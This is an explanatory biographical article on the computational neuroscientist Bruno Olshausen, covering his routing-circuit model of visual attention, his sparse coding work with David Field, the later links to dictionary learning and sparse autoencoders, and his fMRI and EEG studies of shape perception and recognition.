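# Bruno Olshausen: career and scientific work

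## From electrical engineering to a Caltech doctorate, 1984–1994

Bruno Olshausen is an American computational neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he is professor of neuroscience and optometry and has directed the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience since 2005. He studies how brains turn the light reaching the eye into a description of surfaces and objects. He is best known for work on sparse coding, published with the psychologist David Field in 1996. Sparse coding is the idea that the visual cortex describes each image with only a few active neurons out of a large set. In *Biographical Sketch*, Olshausen names the link between the responses of cortical neurons and the statistics of natural images as his main contribution in that area. He came to the subject from electrical engineering, and he has used mathematics to explain neurons and applied what he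 learned about them to image processing and computer hardware.

### Neurons that respond to parts of an image

Computational neuroscientists explain the nervous system by the computations it performs. They write equations or a program for what a circuit of neurons might be doing, then compare the result with anatomy, recordings from living neurons and human perception.

Signals from the eye pass through a relay deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive them. A V1 neuron responds only to certain patterns in a small patch of the visual field, and the patch and patterns together are its receptive field. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, recording from cats around 1960, found many V1 neurons that respond to an edge or bar of a certain position, orientation and scale, and called them simple cells. A simple cell that responds strongly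 to an upright edge may not respond at all when the same edge is turned on its side.

A chain of areas concerned with form runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Receptive fields grow larger along the way, and some neurons in IT respond to whole objects, such as hands and faces, almost regardless of where the object lies or how large it appears. In his doctoral work, Olshausen tried to explain how the brain gets from the responses in V1 to those in IT.

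### Stanford and NASA Ames

Olshausen's *Curriculum Vitae* starts with an internship at the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Hughes Aircraft Company in 1984–85. He earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at Stanford in 1986 and a master's in 1987, with periods in the vision group at NASA's Ames Research Center and in Stanford's robotics laboratory. According to a profile by Picking Brains, the computer scientists' approach to artificial intelligence did not appeal to him at first, but he changed direction in his final year of college after meeting a pioneer of neural networks. The profile gives the pioneer's name as "Bernard Woodrow", almost certainly a misspelling of Bernard Widrow, who taught at Stanford for about 50 years, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bernard Widrow* (2013). Around 1960, Widrow and his student Ted Hoff had built Adaline,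 an artificial neuron that adjusted its input weights step by step to reduce its errors.

After Stanford, Olshausen telephoned Pentti Kanerva, whom he did not know, and asked to join the Sparse Distributed Memory group at NASA Ames. He worked there from 1987 to 1989 on models of visual pattern recognition. Sparse Distributed Memory is Kanerva's design for a memory that recalls a stored pattern from an imperfect copy. Patterns and addresses are strings of bits of the same length, typically 1,000. No machine could hold a storage location for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible addresses, so the memory has far fewer, perhaps a million, at randomly chosen addresses. To store a pattern at an address, the memory activates every location whose own address differs from it by less than a set number of bits. At each of these locations, it adds one to a counter for every 1 in the pattern and subtracts one for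 every 0. To recall a pattern, it activates the locations near the cue, sums their counters for each bit, and outputs a 1 wherever the sum is positive. Similar cues activate many of the same locations, so a pattern that serves as its own address can be recovered in full from a damaged version.

A memory of this kind compares patterns bit by bit. It tolerates noise, but an image of a letter moved a few pixels to the left may differ from the stored letter in most of the bits that matter. Olshausen's next project took up this gap. (He and Kanerva were still publishing together in 2024.)

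### Caltech and St. Louis

Stanford rejected Olshausen's application for a doctorate, but the California Institute of Technology admitted him in 1989 to its program in Computation and Neural Systems. In *The Roots of Neural Networks*, Clavin traces the program to a course on the physics of computation taught in the early 1980s by the physicist Richard Feynman, the engineer Carver Mead and the biophysicist John Hopfield. Hopfield wanted a degree program that combined the study of brains and computers, and with the support of the provost, Robbie Vogt, he became its first chair in 1986. The program drew students from physics and engineering who were strong in mathematics. Caltech says its research helps both to design autonomous machines and to understand how biological brains compute.

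Olshausen's advisers were David Van Essen, a neurobiologist who studied the layout of the primate visual cortex, and Charles Anderson, who also worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1987 the two had proposed a "shifter circuit", a network that could slide an image sideways between one layer of neurons and the next without scrambling it. Olshausen also joined the neurobiologist Gilles Laurent in recording from the brain of a jumping spider. They were looking for shifter circuits in its visual system, according to the acknowledgements of Olshausen's thesis, *Neural Routing Circuits for Forming Invariant Representations of Visual Objects* (1994).

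In 1992 he moved with Van Essen's laboratory to the Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis. He told Picking Brains that having to explain his models to medical researchers "forced me to communicate more directly as a neuroscientist". He finished his main paper on the model there, with both advisers as co-authors, and submitted his thesis in January 1994.

### Separating "what" from "where"

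The same face casts a different image on the retina each time it moves, approaches or recedes. Giving the brain a separate detector for every object at every position and size would require far too many cells. V1 does something like this just for edges, and it uses millions of simple cells. With separate detectors, a person would also have to see each new face in every possible place before being able to recognize it anywhere.

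Olshausen argued that the brain should instead use separate sets of neurons to represent what an object is and where it is. If each of 16 neurons stands for one combination of identity and place, together they can cover four identities at four places. If eight neurons represent identity and the other eight represent place, they can cover eight of each. But when a scene contains two objects, the neurons don't indicate which identity goes with which place. The system must therefore deal with one object at a time, which in Olshausen's account is the purpose of visual attention.

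Other researchers had tried to do without such a step. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron, a layered network from 1980, detects features and then pools each one over neighboring positions, so that a small shift doesn't affect the result. Olshausen objected that pooling discards the features' positions, which are needed to distinguish a face from a jumble of the same eyes, nose and mouth. It also loses the object's location, which people plainly retain. He proposed instead moving the image of the object, with its layout intact, into a standard frame.

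### The dynamic routing circuit

The model appeared in full as Olshausen, Anderson and Van Essen (1993), *A Neurobiological Model of Visual Attention and Invariant Pattern Recognition*. It has an input layer, which stands for V1, and a smaller output layer, which stands for IT. A "window of attention" covers part of the input, and the circuit copies whatever lies inside the window onto the output. Nerve fibers cannot regrow every time attention moves, so the circuit contains a further set of cells, the control neurons, that strengthen some of the existing connections and shut off the rest. In the notation of the thesis, slightly simplified:

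outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ inputⱼ

wᵢⱼ = Σₖ cₖ Γᵢⱼₖ

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from input node j to output node i, and cₖ, a number between 0 and 1, is the activity of control neuron k. The fixed number Γᵢⱼₖ is the influence of control neuron k on that connection, and is zero for most combinations of i, j and k. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that control activity multiplies the input, whereas an ordinary network only adds its inputs.

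The smallest circuit in the thesis has nine inputs and five outputs. If control neuron k opens the connection from input i + k to output i, then activating only neuron 2 makes the outputs copy inputs 3 to 7, and activating only neuron 3 makes them copy inputs 4 to 8. Switching from neuron 2 to neuron 3 therefore keeps the output the same when an object moves one step to the right. For a larger window of inputs, several inputs converge on each output, and the copy loses detail.

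In this toy example each control neuron sets the whole window, so in a brain it would have to reach an enormous number of connections. Giving every connection its own control neuron would require far too many cells. Olshausen and colleagues compromised by having each control neuron govern a local block of connections, with overlapping blocks combining to form the window.

Something still has to choose the window. The circuit does so with no outside command, by repeating a cycle:

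1. It blurs the scene, so that objects become blobs.
2. It fits the window to the brightest or largest blob.
3. It passes the sharp image inside the window to an associative memory.
4. If the memory finds a good match, the system notes the object's identity, position and size.
5. It inhibits the active control neurons, and the next blob wins the window.

For the second step each control neuron follows a differential equation:

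duₖ/dt + uₖ/τ = η Σᵢⱼ Gᵢ Γᵢⱼₖ inputⱼ + ηβ Σₗ Tₖₗ cₗ

The internal state uₖ determines the activity cₖ through an S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1. G is the shape of an ideal blob, so the first term on the right measures how blob-like the output would be if control neuron k alone determined it. The second term makes the control neurons compete. In the simplest version, Tₖₗ is −1 for every pair of different neurons, and the neuron with the strongest blob silences the others. The constants τ, η and β set the rate of decay, the speed of adjustment and the weight of the competition.

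Recognition uses a Hopfield network, a memory that stores each pattern as a low point in an "energy" landscape. The network's activity moves downhill to the nearest low point. The equation for the control neurons stays the same, except that V, the memory's current output, replaces G. The memory's provisional identification of the object thus helps to center the window, which in turn improves the identification.

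In the thesis Olshausen also gave the scheme a probabilistic reading. The circuit is looking for the identity and place that are most probable given the image, and by Bayes' rule

P(what, where | image) ∝ P(image | what, where) P(what) P(where).

The last two factors separate because, for the most part, any object can appear anywhere. The circuit can then roughly estimate where an object is before identifying it, which avoids searching every combination of "what" and "where".

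### The simulation

Olshausen and colleagues tested the cycle on a small computer model with an input grid of 22 × 22 nodes and an output grid of 8 × 8. Three sets of control neurons provided windows of 8 × 8, 11 × 11 and 16 × 16 nodes, with one neuron for each window position. The memory had 64 fully interconnected units, one per output node, and stored two patterns, an "A" and a "C".

The input contained both letters. In blob-search mode the window settled on the A, which was brighter overall, and the output showed a blurred A. The program then switched to recognition. The blurred letter pushed the memory toward the right pattern even though the window was slightly off, and the memory's output corrected the window, which sharpened the fine detail. After a fixed time the program reported the letter and its position, inhibited the winning control neurons and returned to blob search. The window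 then settled on the C, and the circuit recognized it in the same way.

The demonstration shows that the equations can find, center and identify an object without being given its location. It is weak evidence about recognition in general, because the memory held only two letters and the program set when to switch modes.

### From 22 nodes to the visual cortex

A brain-sized version is limited by the number of connections a neuron can receive. Olshausen and colleagues estimated that V1 receives about 300,000 samples of the retinal image, or roughly 550 across. They set the resolution of the window of attention at about 30 × 30 samples, based on studies of visual acuity and recognition. They estimated that each IT neuron would need nearly a million inputs if it drew directly on V1, whereas a plausible number is about 1,000.

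Using several stages solves the problem. The one-dimensional illustration has successive layers of 33, 29, 21 and 5 nodes, and each node receives five inputs. These inputs are adjacent at the first stage, two nodes apart at the second and four apart at the third, so an output node with only five direct connections can reach 29 of the 33 input nodes. The lower stages make fine adjustments to the window, while the upper ones make large jumps. The proposed cortical network has two layers in V1 and one each in V2, V4 and IT, with about 1,000 inputs per node.

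Olshausen, Anderson and Van Essen published the more elaborate design from the thesis in 1995, in *A multiscale dynamic routing circuit for forming size- and position-invariant object representations*. The circuit's input holds copies of the image at several resolutions, so a large change in window size requires only a switch from one copy to another.

They proposed that the control neurons were in the pulvinar, a large nucleus of the thalamus that exchanges connections with every area on the path from V1 to IT. The first stage would need about 250,000 control neurons and the second about 175,000, and the pulvinar probably has at least a million cells. The fit is looser than these figures suggest, because each node in the model stands for hundreds of real neurons and one pulvinar cell would have to influence some 100,000 connections. They therefore added helper neurons in the deep layers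 of the cortex.

In an appendix to his thesis, Olshausen set out the case against the pulvinar's proposed role in attention. The pulvinar connects to nearly every visual area and to many other parts of the brain, which suggests a more general role. Monkeys with pulvinar damage had also shown no distinct loss of pattern recognition or visual search. Olshausen replied that the tests were too easy, since a window of 30 × 30 samples is easily enough to tell a large N from a Z. He noted that the pulvinar had a similar role in almost every theory of attention, but conceded that this agreement might be "an artifact of the sociology of science".

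### Predictions and evidence

If the circuit exists, a neuron's receptive field should move when attention moves and shrink when attention narrows. A 1985 experiment by Jeffrey Moran and Robert Desimone gave some support for this. They placed two bars inside the receptive field of a V4 neuron and trained a monkey to attend to one of them, and the neuron's response to the other bar fell sharply. Closed connections would have this effect, but so would other mechanisms that weaken unattended signals, and they had not mapped the receptive fields precisely.

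Charles Connor and colleagues, working with Van Essen, then began to map receptive fields in V4. Olshausen reported that the fields did shift toward the attended place, by at most about 2° when the window of attention moved about 5°. He called this shift modest, since the model predicted an average of about half the window's movement. He suggested that the shift may have been small because the neurons had begun to relax to their unattended state before they were measured. The size of the fields hardly changed when the attended object became four times larger. The 1993 paper had allowed for V4 fields up to 100 times narrower than normal, though Olshausen and his co-authors thought that figure unlikely. Olshausen answered that the revised model made no clear prediction about size for an intermediate area such as V4. This is fair, but it also makes the model harder to refute.

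Later experiments followed much the same pattern. In 2006 Thilo Womelsdorf and colleagues found that receptive fields in MT, a cortical area concerned with motion, shift toward the attended location but shrink only slightly. Olshausen had also suggested temporarily switching off the pulvinar while recording from V4. Huihui Zhou, Robert Schafer and Desimone did this in 2016 and found that the effects of attention in V4 weakened and that the monkeys' behavior was badly impaired in the affected part of the visual field. But ordinary visual responses in V4 weakened too, and the pulvinar's signals appeared to reflect what it received from the cortex. The pulvinar is evidently necessary for normal attention, but it is much less certain that it steers a window in the way Olshausen proposed. Nobody has identified the control neurons his equations require, which would gate individual connections.

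A second prediction is that people should become much worse at telling patterns apart once the distinguishing detail is finer than 15 cycles of light and dark across the object, because a window 30 samples wide can carry no more than that. Olshausen knew of no experiment that had measured this while controlling where the subjects attended.

The model could shift and rescale an image but could not rotate it, and it did not account for three-dimensional objects. Olshausen and his coauthors suggested that a person could direct attention at will through brain areas with access to the control neurons, but they did not include this in their circuits. They wired the control neurons by hand and did not know how such a circuit could develop through experience. They also treated each node as a sample of brightness, although V1 was known to be full of simple cells tuned to orientation and scale. Olshausen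 assumed that routing would work in much the same way whatever the nodes represented, and left open why the cortex uses those features.

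## Sparse coding with David Field at Cornell and MIT, 1994–1997

Olshausen next studied why V1 describes images in terms of edges and bars. From 1994 to 1996 he was a postdoctoral fellow with David Field in Cornell University's psychology department. His entry in Neurotree, a database of scientists' mentors and grants, lists a federal fellowship for a project there, "Efficient Visual Coding Strategies". He was also applying for faculty jobs, but his first choice, UC Davis, turned him down, so in 1996 he took a second fellowship, at MIT's Center for Biological and Computational Learning. "I was going to wait till the right thing came along", he told Picking Brains. Davis called back with an offer while he was at MIT.

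### Efficient codes and sparse codes

The physiologist Horace Barlow had argued since the early 1960s that the senses should recode their input to remove redundancy. Natural images are highly redundant because neighboring pixels usually have similar brightness and a single edge determines the values of many pixels. In an efficient code, each neuron would represent a separate component of the image, and its activity would not help predict the activity of the others.

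Barlow later expressed the goal in terms of entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value. For a set of neurons with activities a₁ to aₙ,

H(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ H(a₁) + … + H(aₙ)

and the two sides are equal only if the neurons are statistically independent. If the code keeps all the information in the image, the left side stays fixed. Lowering the entropy of each neuron then brings the right side down toward it, which makes the neurons more independent. A neuron that is nearly always silent and occasionally very active has low entropy. For a given variance, a Gaussian bell curve has the highest entropy of all.

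Field had been studying natural images. In 1987 he compared their statistics with the responses of cortical cells, and by 1994 he was arguing that they have a sparse structure, meaning that a few descriptors from a large set are enough to describe any one image. He had also shown that filters resembling simple cells respond sparsely to natural images, but he had chosen those filters in advance. It was still unclear whether a program that started with random patterns, optimizing only for sparseness, would produce the same filters. Olshausen and Field answered that question in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, published in *Nature* in June 1996.

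### Why principal components analysis fails

The receptive fields of simple cells are localized, oriented and bandpass (tuned to a limited range of scales). Several groups had trained networks on natural images to try to obtain such fields. Many used principal components analysis, which finds the pattern along which image patches vary most, then the pattern that accounts for the most remaining variance without overlapping the first, and so on.

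Olshausen and Field computed all 64 components of 8 × 8 patches from natural scenes. The patterns spread across the whole patch, and most of them looked like no known cortical receptive field. A few of the early ones looked oriented, but only because they consisted of a few coarse waves. A control showed that the patterns looked this way because they did not depend on the edges in the scenes. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall), and an edge occurs where waves of many frequencies line up. Olshausen and Field kept the amplitudes of natural images but randomized the phases, which turns a scene into cloudy noise without edges. The resulting components looked identical to those from the original scenes.

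Principal components analysis uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which depend only on an image's amplitude spectrum. It takes at least three points to tell a line from scattered dots. Olshausen and Field (1996) showed this in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* with a picture of squiggly lines. They synthesized a new image that matched the joint statistics of every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart, but it contained no lines. Matching the statistics of whole 3 × 3 blocks instead restored short oriented segments.

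The case against pairwise statistics has since weakened slightly. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, cite work on image patches that fade out toward their borders. Groups of principal components from such patches can be combined into Gabor functions, wave patterns that fade away from a center and that physiologists often fit to simple cells. However, fading the patches imposes localization, which was one of the three properties to be explained.

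### The 1996 algorithm

The model treats an image patch I as a weighted sum of basis functions φᵢ, which are themselves small images:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The coefficients aᵢ change with every image and stand for the activity of neurons. The basis functions change only slowly, through learning. Both are chosen to make a single cost as small as possible:

E = Σₓᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

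The first term is the squared error between the image and its reconstruction. The second term penalizes activity, where λ sets the weight of the penalty and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried log(1 + x²), |x| and −exp(−x²) for the function S and got similar results.

Such a penalty favors activity concentrated in a few coefficients. For example, with two coefficients and S(x) = log(1 + x²), leaving out the constants, the total penalty is log 2, or 0.69, for activity of (1, 0) and 0.81 for (0.71, 0.71), although the two vectors have the same length. A penalty of x² would be 1 for both.

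Learning alternates between two steps. In the inner step the basis functions stay fixed while the coefficients settle to their best values for the current image:

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

Here bᵢ measures how well basis function i matches the image, and Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between basis functions i and j. The second term makes units with similar basis functions suppress one another. The third pushes every coefficient toward zero. The outer step then changes the basis functions slightly, using an average over many images:

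Δφᵢ(x, y) = η ⟨aᵢ [I(x, y) − Î(x, y)]⟩

where Î is the reconstruction and η the learning rate. If the reconstructions keep missing the end of an edge, the basis functions active for those images grow a little toward it. The program also adjusts the length of each basis function to keep the variance of all the coefficients equal. Without this, it could lower the penalty just by making the basis functions larger and the coefficients smaller.

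George Harpur, who was working on a similar network, pointed out that the cost function could be interpreted in Bayesian terms, as Olshausen had done with his routing circuit. The error term corresponds to the probability of the image given the coefficients, and the penalty to the probability of the coefficients before the image is seen. The inner step therefore searches for the most probable explanation of the image, assuming that active causes are rare.

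### Learning from ten photographs

Olshausen and Field began with artificial images made of scattered pixels, gratings, or overlapping Gabor functions. The program started from random basis functions and recovered these components each time.

They then used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels. They filtered out the very finest detail and evened out the strength of the rest, because coarse detail would otherwise have dominated the squared error. The program trained 192 basis functions on 16 × 16 pixel patches, updating the functions after every 100 patches. It reached a stable solution after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

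Nearly all the resulting basis functions were localized, oriented and bandpass, except the coarsest, which filled the patch. Together, the basis functions covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. To compare them with physiology, Olshausen and Field mapped each unit's response to single spots of light, much as an experimenter maps a neuron. The receptive fields had nearly the same form as the basis functions.

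| | Learned code | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy per coefficient | 4.0 bits | 4.6 bits with random basis functions |
| Kurtosis | 20 | 7 with random basis functions |
| Bandwidth | 1.1 octaves | about 1.5 octaves in simple cells |
| Length divided by width | 1.3 | about 2 in simple cells |

Kurtosis measures how sharply a distribution peaks and how heavy its tails are, and it is zero for a Gaussian. The random basis functions already gave a kurtosis of 7 because the inner step makes any code sparser, so only the rise from 7 to 20 came from learning. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. An octave is a doubling of frequency. The learned fields were tuned to a somewhat narrower range of scales than real ones and were shorter relative to their width. Olshausen and Field called the values "reasonably similar", which seems fair because both measures varied widely among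 the basis functions.

Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained similar filters with independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent ingredients, and Harpur and Richard Prager did so with their own network. These results make it less likely that the filters were an accident of one algorithm, but one can't tell from edge-like filters which of these algorithms, if any, the cortex uses. Later researchers obtained such filters by pursuing quite different goals, such as finding features that change slowly over time.

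### More basis functions than dimensions

In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field described the method more fully and asked what an overcomplete code would mean for real neurons. V1 is extremely overcomplete. Van Essen and Anderson, Olshausen's doctoral advisers, had estimated that about 100,000 cortical neurons analyze signals from a patch of 14 × 14 input fibers, or roughly 500 neurons per fiber.

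In an overcomplete code, many sets of coefficients give exactly the same image, and the sparseness penalty determines which set is used. For example, a two-pixel image might be coded with three basis functions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), with |x| as the penalty. The image (1, 0) has the lowest penalty when it is described with the first function alone, and (0, 1) with the second alone. Their sum, (1, 1), could be described with both at a penalty of 2, but the third function alone can describe it at a penalty of 1.41. The units for the first two functions, each active for one half of the image, are therefore inactive when the halves appear together.

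The model's units respond nonlinearly, even though the model represents an image as a sum of basis functions. A unit's response to the sum of two images can differ from the sum of its responses to each. Olshausen and Field suggested that this might explain the mild nonlinearities physiologists had found in simple cells. It also led them to predict that a neuron's response to part of a natural image should depend on whether other neurons can account for that part better.

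Lewicki and Sejnowski reported in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* that the 1996 algorithm tended to break down when the noise was low and there were many basis functions, as in very overcomplete codes. They derived an alternative from a probabilistic model.

### How well the fields match

The 1996 paper ended by listing what the model left out. The model did not explain direction selectivity, the preference of many simple cells for movement in one direction, which it could hardly have learned from still photographs. It also did not explain complex cells, V1 neurons that respond to an edge in much the same way wherever it falls in their receptive field, or the highly nonlinear cells of later areas. Others have since extended sparse coding to motion, color and complex cells, though Olshausen and Field concluded in a 2005 review that most of what V1 does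 was still unexplained.

In 2002 the neurophysiologist Dario Ringach compared the model's learned receptive fields with those he had recorded from simple cells in monkeys, and found that the model's were too uniform. Some real cells have small, round receptive fields with no preferred orientation, and others have fields with many parallel stripes, whereas the model produced mostly edge detectors.

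Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the mismatch to the penalty. For small x, log(1 + x²) is close to x², so slight activity is barely penalized and many units stay weakly active, which they called soft sparseness. Their own network used hard sparseness, with a fixed penalty for each active neuron however strong its response. They trained both models on natural images, with three times as many units as pixels, and compared the results with Ringach's recordings of 146 monkey cells. The hard version produced blobs and striped fields as well as edges, and its spread of shapes was much closer to that of the recorded cells. It also needed almost ten times fewer spikes to transmit an image reliably.

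Rehn and Sommer chose the sparseness setting that best fitted the recordings for each model, so the agreement is partly due to tuning. The original model was tuned in the same way and still failed, so the comparison between the two is sound.

### Could neurons do it?

The inner step already looks like a circuit, but an awkward one, since units never fall completely silent and each keeps inhibiting its neighbors. The electrical engineer Christopher Rozell, who worked at Berkeley in 2007–08 and later moved to Georgia Tech, devised a better one with Don Johnson, Richard Baraniuk and Olshausen. They published it in 2008 as the locally competitive algorithm. Each unit has an internal state uᵢ, comparable to a neuron's membrane voltage, and an output aᵢ:

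τ duᵢ/dt = bᵢ − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ

aᵢ = T(uᵢ)

The threshold function T outputs zero when uᵢ is between −λ and λ, and otherwise moves uᵢ toward zero by λ. The image charges each unit in proportion to how well the unit matches it, the charge leaks away, and only units above threshold inhibit others. With this T, the circuit settles at the minimum of the squared error plus a penalty proportional to |x|. A threshold that leaves larger values unchanged gives a result closer to hard sparseness.

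Suppose that two basis functions of length 1 overlap by 0.8, the threshold is 0.1, and the image is exactly the first function. The matches are 1 and 0.8, so both units would be active without competition. But once the first unit settles at 0.9, it subtracts 0.72 from the second, whose state falls to 0.08, below the threshold, and the second unit becomes inactive. Olshausen lists a patent application with Rozell and others for an analog device that computes sparse codes.

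The outer step is harder to reconcile with biology. Olshausen and Field wrote that their learning rule could be implemented locally, because a connection needs only the activity of its unit and the remaining error at its pixel. In *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons* (2011), Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese objected that the error at a pixel depends on the activity and connections of every other unit, which a synapse cannot access. Whether the rule is local depends on whether a separate group of neurons computes the error and sends it back.

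Zylberberg and colleagues built a network that doesn't need one. Its neurons fire discrete spikes, on average 0.05 per image. Three rules govern learning:

- A connection from a pixel changes according to that pixel, the neuron's own spikes and the connection's present strength.
- Inhibition between two neurons grows if they fire together more often than chance would predict.
- A neuron's threshold rises if it fires too often and falls if it fires too rarely.

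When few neurons fire at once and their firing is uncorrelated, the other neurons' total contribution to the error is close to zero on average, so the local rule approximates the original one. They trained 1,536 neurons on 16 × 16 patches of Olshausen and Field's photographs and obtained blobs, Gabor-like fields and long edge detectors, like those found in monkeys. This shows that a sparse code could be learned with realistic synapses, but not that V1 learns one this way. That idea can be tested, because the network predicts a particular skewed distribution of inhibitory connection strengths.

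### From image patches to AI models

Outside neuroscience the method became known as dictionary learning, where the basis functions are the dictionary. Engineers used it, for example, to remove noise from photographs. An image has a sparse description in a dictionary learned from images but random noise does not, so a sparse reconstruction omits most of the noise. Olshausen describes sparse coding as "now central to much of image and signal processing". Later programs learned dictionaries from much larger collections of images and replaced separate patches with basis functions that slide across the whole picture. Fujita (2026) points out in *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* that the inner step remained the bottleneck, because the program must still search for each new input's coefficients.

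Sparse autoencoders avoid the search. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) traces these networks directly to Olshausen and Field's papers of 1996 and 1997. Researchers use them to look for interpretable features inside AI models, where a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a model represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature its own direction in the space of neural activity, with directions that overlap. If so, finding those directions is an overcomplete coding problem, with the model's internal activity in place of an image.

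For an activity vector e, a typical sparse autoencoder computes

z = f(W₁(e − c) + d)

ê = W₂z + c

where c and d are fixed offsets and f is a simple function that sets many of the values to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between e and its reconstruction ê, plus a sparseness penalty on z. The columns of W₂ are the basis functions and z holds the coefficients, so the cost is essentially that of 1996. The difference lies in W₁, the encoder, which the program learns along with W₂ and which produces the coefficients in one pass. The 1996 algorithm has no encoder and works out the coefficients afresh for each input, letting the units compete until they settle.

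One pass takes far less computation than a full search, which matters because models produce enormous amounts of activity to analyze, but its results can be worse. In the example of the two overlapping functions, an encoder that only measured the matches and applied the threshold would output 0.9 and 0.7, where the competing units output 0.9 and 0. Training can help an encoder compensate, though not perfectly for every input when there are many overlapping functions. Fujita tested a compromise on a layered sparse coding model, using an encoder for a first guess and then a few steps of the older kind of search. This gave better results than the encoder alone and was much faster than a full search.

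Researchers disagree about how interpretable the resulting features are. Chiaburu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of three image models. They had a language model describe what selected units responded to, scored each description by how well it predicted the unit's activity on other images, and checked this score in a study with human participants. The usual measures of quality, including reconstruction error and sparseness, did not agree with the score or with one another. Olshausen and Field could compare their basis functions with decades of recordings from V1, but nobody has an independent list of the features in an AI model against which to check a sparse autoencoder.

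## UC Davis, the Redwood Neuroscience Institute and the move to Berkeley, 1996–2005

Olshausen joined UC Davis in 1996 as an assistant professor in the Department of Psychology and the Center for Neuroscience. He became an associate professor in 2001, and in 2003 he moved from Psychology to the Department of Neurobiology, Physiology and Behavior. At Davis he continued to develop sparse coding and began measuring people's brain activity as they looked at pictures.

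In 2000, Olshausen and Jarrod Millman replaced the model's smooth sparseness penalty with two overlapping bell curves for each coefficient, a narrow one for inactive units and a wide one for active units. In 2003 he trained the model on movies and obtained basis functions that move, which could account for the direction selectivity missing from the 1996 version. He and Horace Barlow, whose ideas about redundancy had inspired the model, published a paper in 2004 on how motion blur could help the brain judge the direction of movement.

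In their 2001 review, *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, Olshausen and Eero Simoncelli of New York University described two ways to test whether the visual system codes images efficiently. Researchers can record neurons' responses to natural images and measure how independent those responses are, or they can derive an efficient code from the images and compare it with neurons, as Olshausen and Field had done.

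The review also covered a regularity that a weighted sum of pixels cannot remove. The outputs of two neighboring edge filters may be uncorrelated, yet when one is large, whether positive or negative, the other tends to be large too. Dividing each filter's squared output Lᵢ² by a weighted sum of the others removes much of this dependence:

rᵢ = Lᵢ² / (σ² + Σⱼ wⱼ Lⱼ²)

Physiologists already used this kind of division, called normalization, to explain why the responses of V1 neurons level off at high contrast, and natural scene statistics gave a reason for normalization.

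### Seeing a shape lowers activity in V1

To study how the brain groups lines into shapes, Scott Murray, Daniel Kersten, Olshausen and two colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Their paper, *Shape Perception Reduces Activity in Human Primary Visual Cortex*, appeared in 2002. Participants viewed lines or moving dots that sometimes formed a coherent shape. When they did, activity rose in the lateral occipital complex, a higher area that responds to objects, and fell in the primary visual cortex (V1).

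Olshausen and his co-authors thought this fitted predictive coding, a theory in which higher areas send predictions to lower ones. The lower areas subtract these predictions from the incoming signal and send only the error back up. The error corresponds to the difference between the image and its reconstruction in the sparse coding model. Once a higher area has found a shape that accounts for the lines, V1 has less error to send.

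However, fMRI measures the combined activity of many neurons, and feedback could lower that total in other ways. Suppose that four V1 neurons respond to a line with strengths of 7, 3, 3 and 3, and that the first fits the line best. Subtracting a prediction might reduce the first response to 1, for a total of 10. Feedback that sharpened the response would leave the 7 alone and reduce each of the others to 1, also for a total of 10. In the first case V1 signals the part of the input that the higher area did not predict, while in the second it signals the line more clearly.

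Later experiments confirmed the drop in activity but complicated the explanation. In *Topographic signatures of global object perception in human visual cortex*, Stoll, Finlayson and Schwarzkopf used displays that people see alternately as one moving object and as separate moving pieces, although the image stays the same. Activity in lower visual cortex fell when people saw one object, even if the pieces did not group into a shape. With a smaller display, the drop was roughly confined to the part of the visual field that the display covered, and activity rose around it. The researchers suggested that this pattern helps separate figure from ground.

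Another challenge concerns an illusion in which three discs, each missing a wedge, make people see a triangle. Activity in early visual cortex rises where people see the triangle and falls at the discs, a pattern that other researchers had taken as support for predictive coding. In *Amodal completion instead of predictive coding can explain activity suppression*, Yan, Pérez Bellido and de Lange proposed that activity falls at the discs because people see them as whole discs partly hidden behind the triangle. Murray and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that V1 activity depends on how a person organizes an image, but weaker evidence that V1 computes prediction errors.

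### How fast people recognize objects

If feedback helps people recognize objects, signals must have time to travel up the visual system and back. In 1996 Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot had flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people whether each contained an animal. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG) and averaged it over many trials. The averages for pictures with and without animals diverged after about 150 milliseconds. Many researchers concluded that recognition takes a single upward sweep through the visual areas, which leaves little time for feedback.

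The pictures with animals also differed from the others in simpler ways, such as their colors and textures. In *Timecourse of neural signatures of object recognition*, Johnson and Olshausen (2003) separated two signals. One began around 135 milliseconds after the picture appeared and was present when the two groups of images differed in low-level features. The other began between 150 and 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and began later on trials where the person responded later. The early signal did not vary with reaction time in this way, so Johnson and Olshausen linked recognition to the later one.

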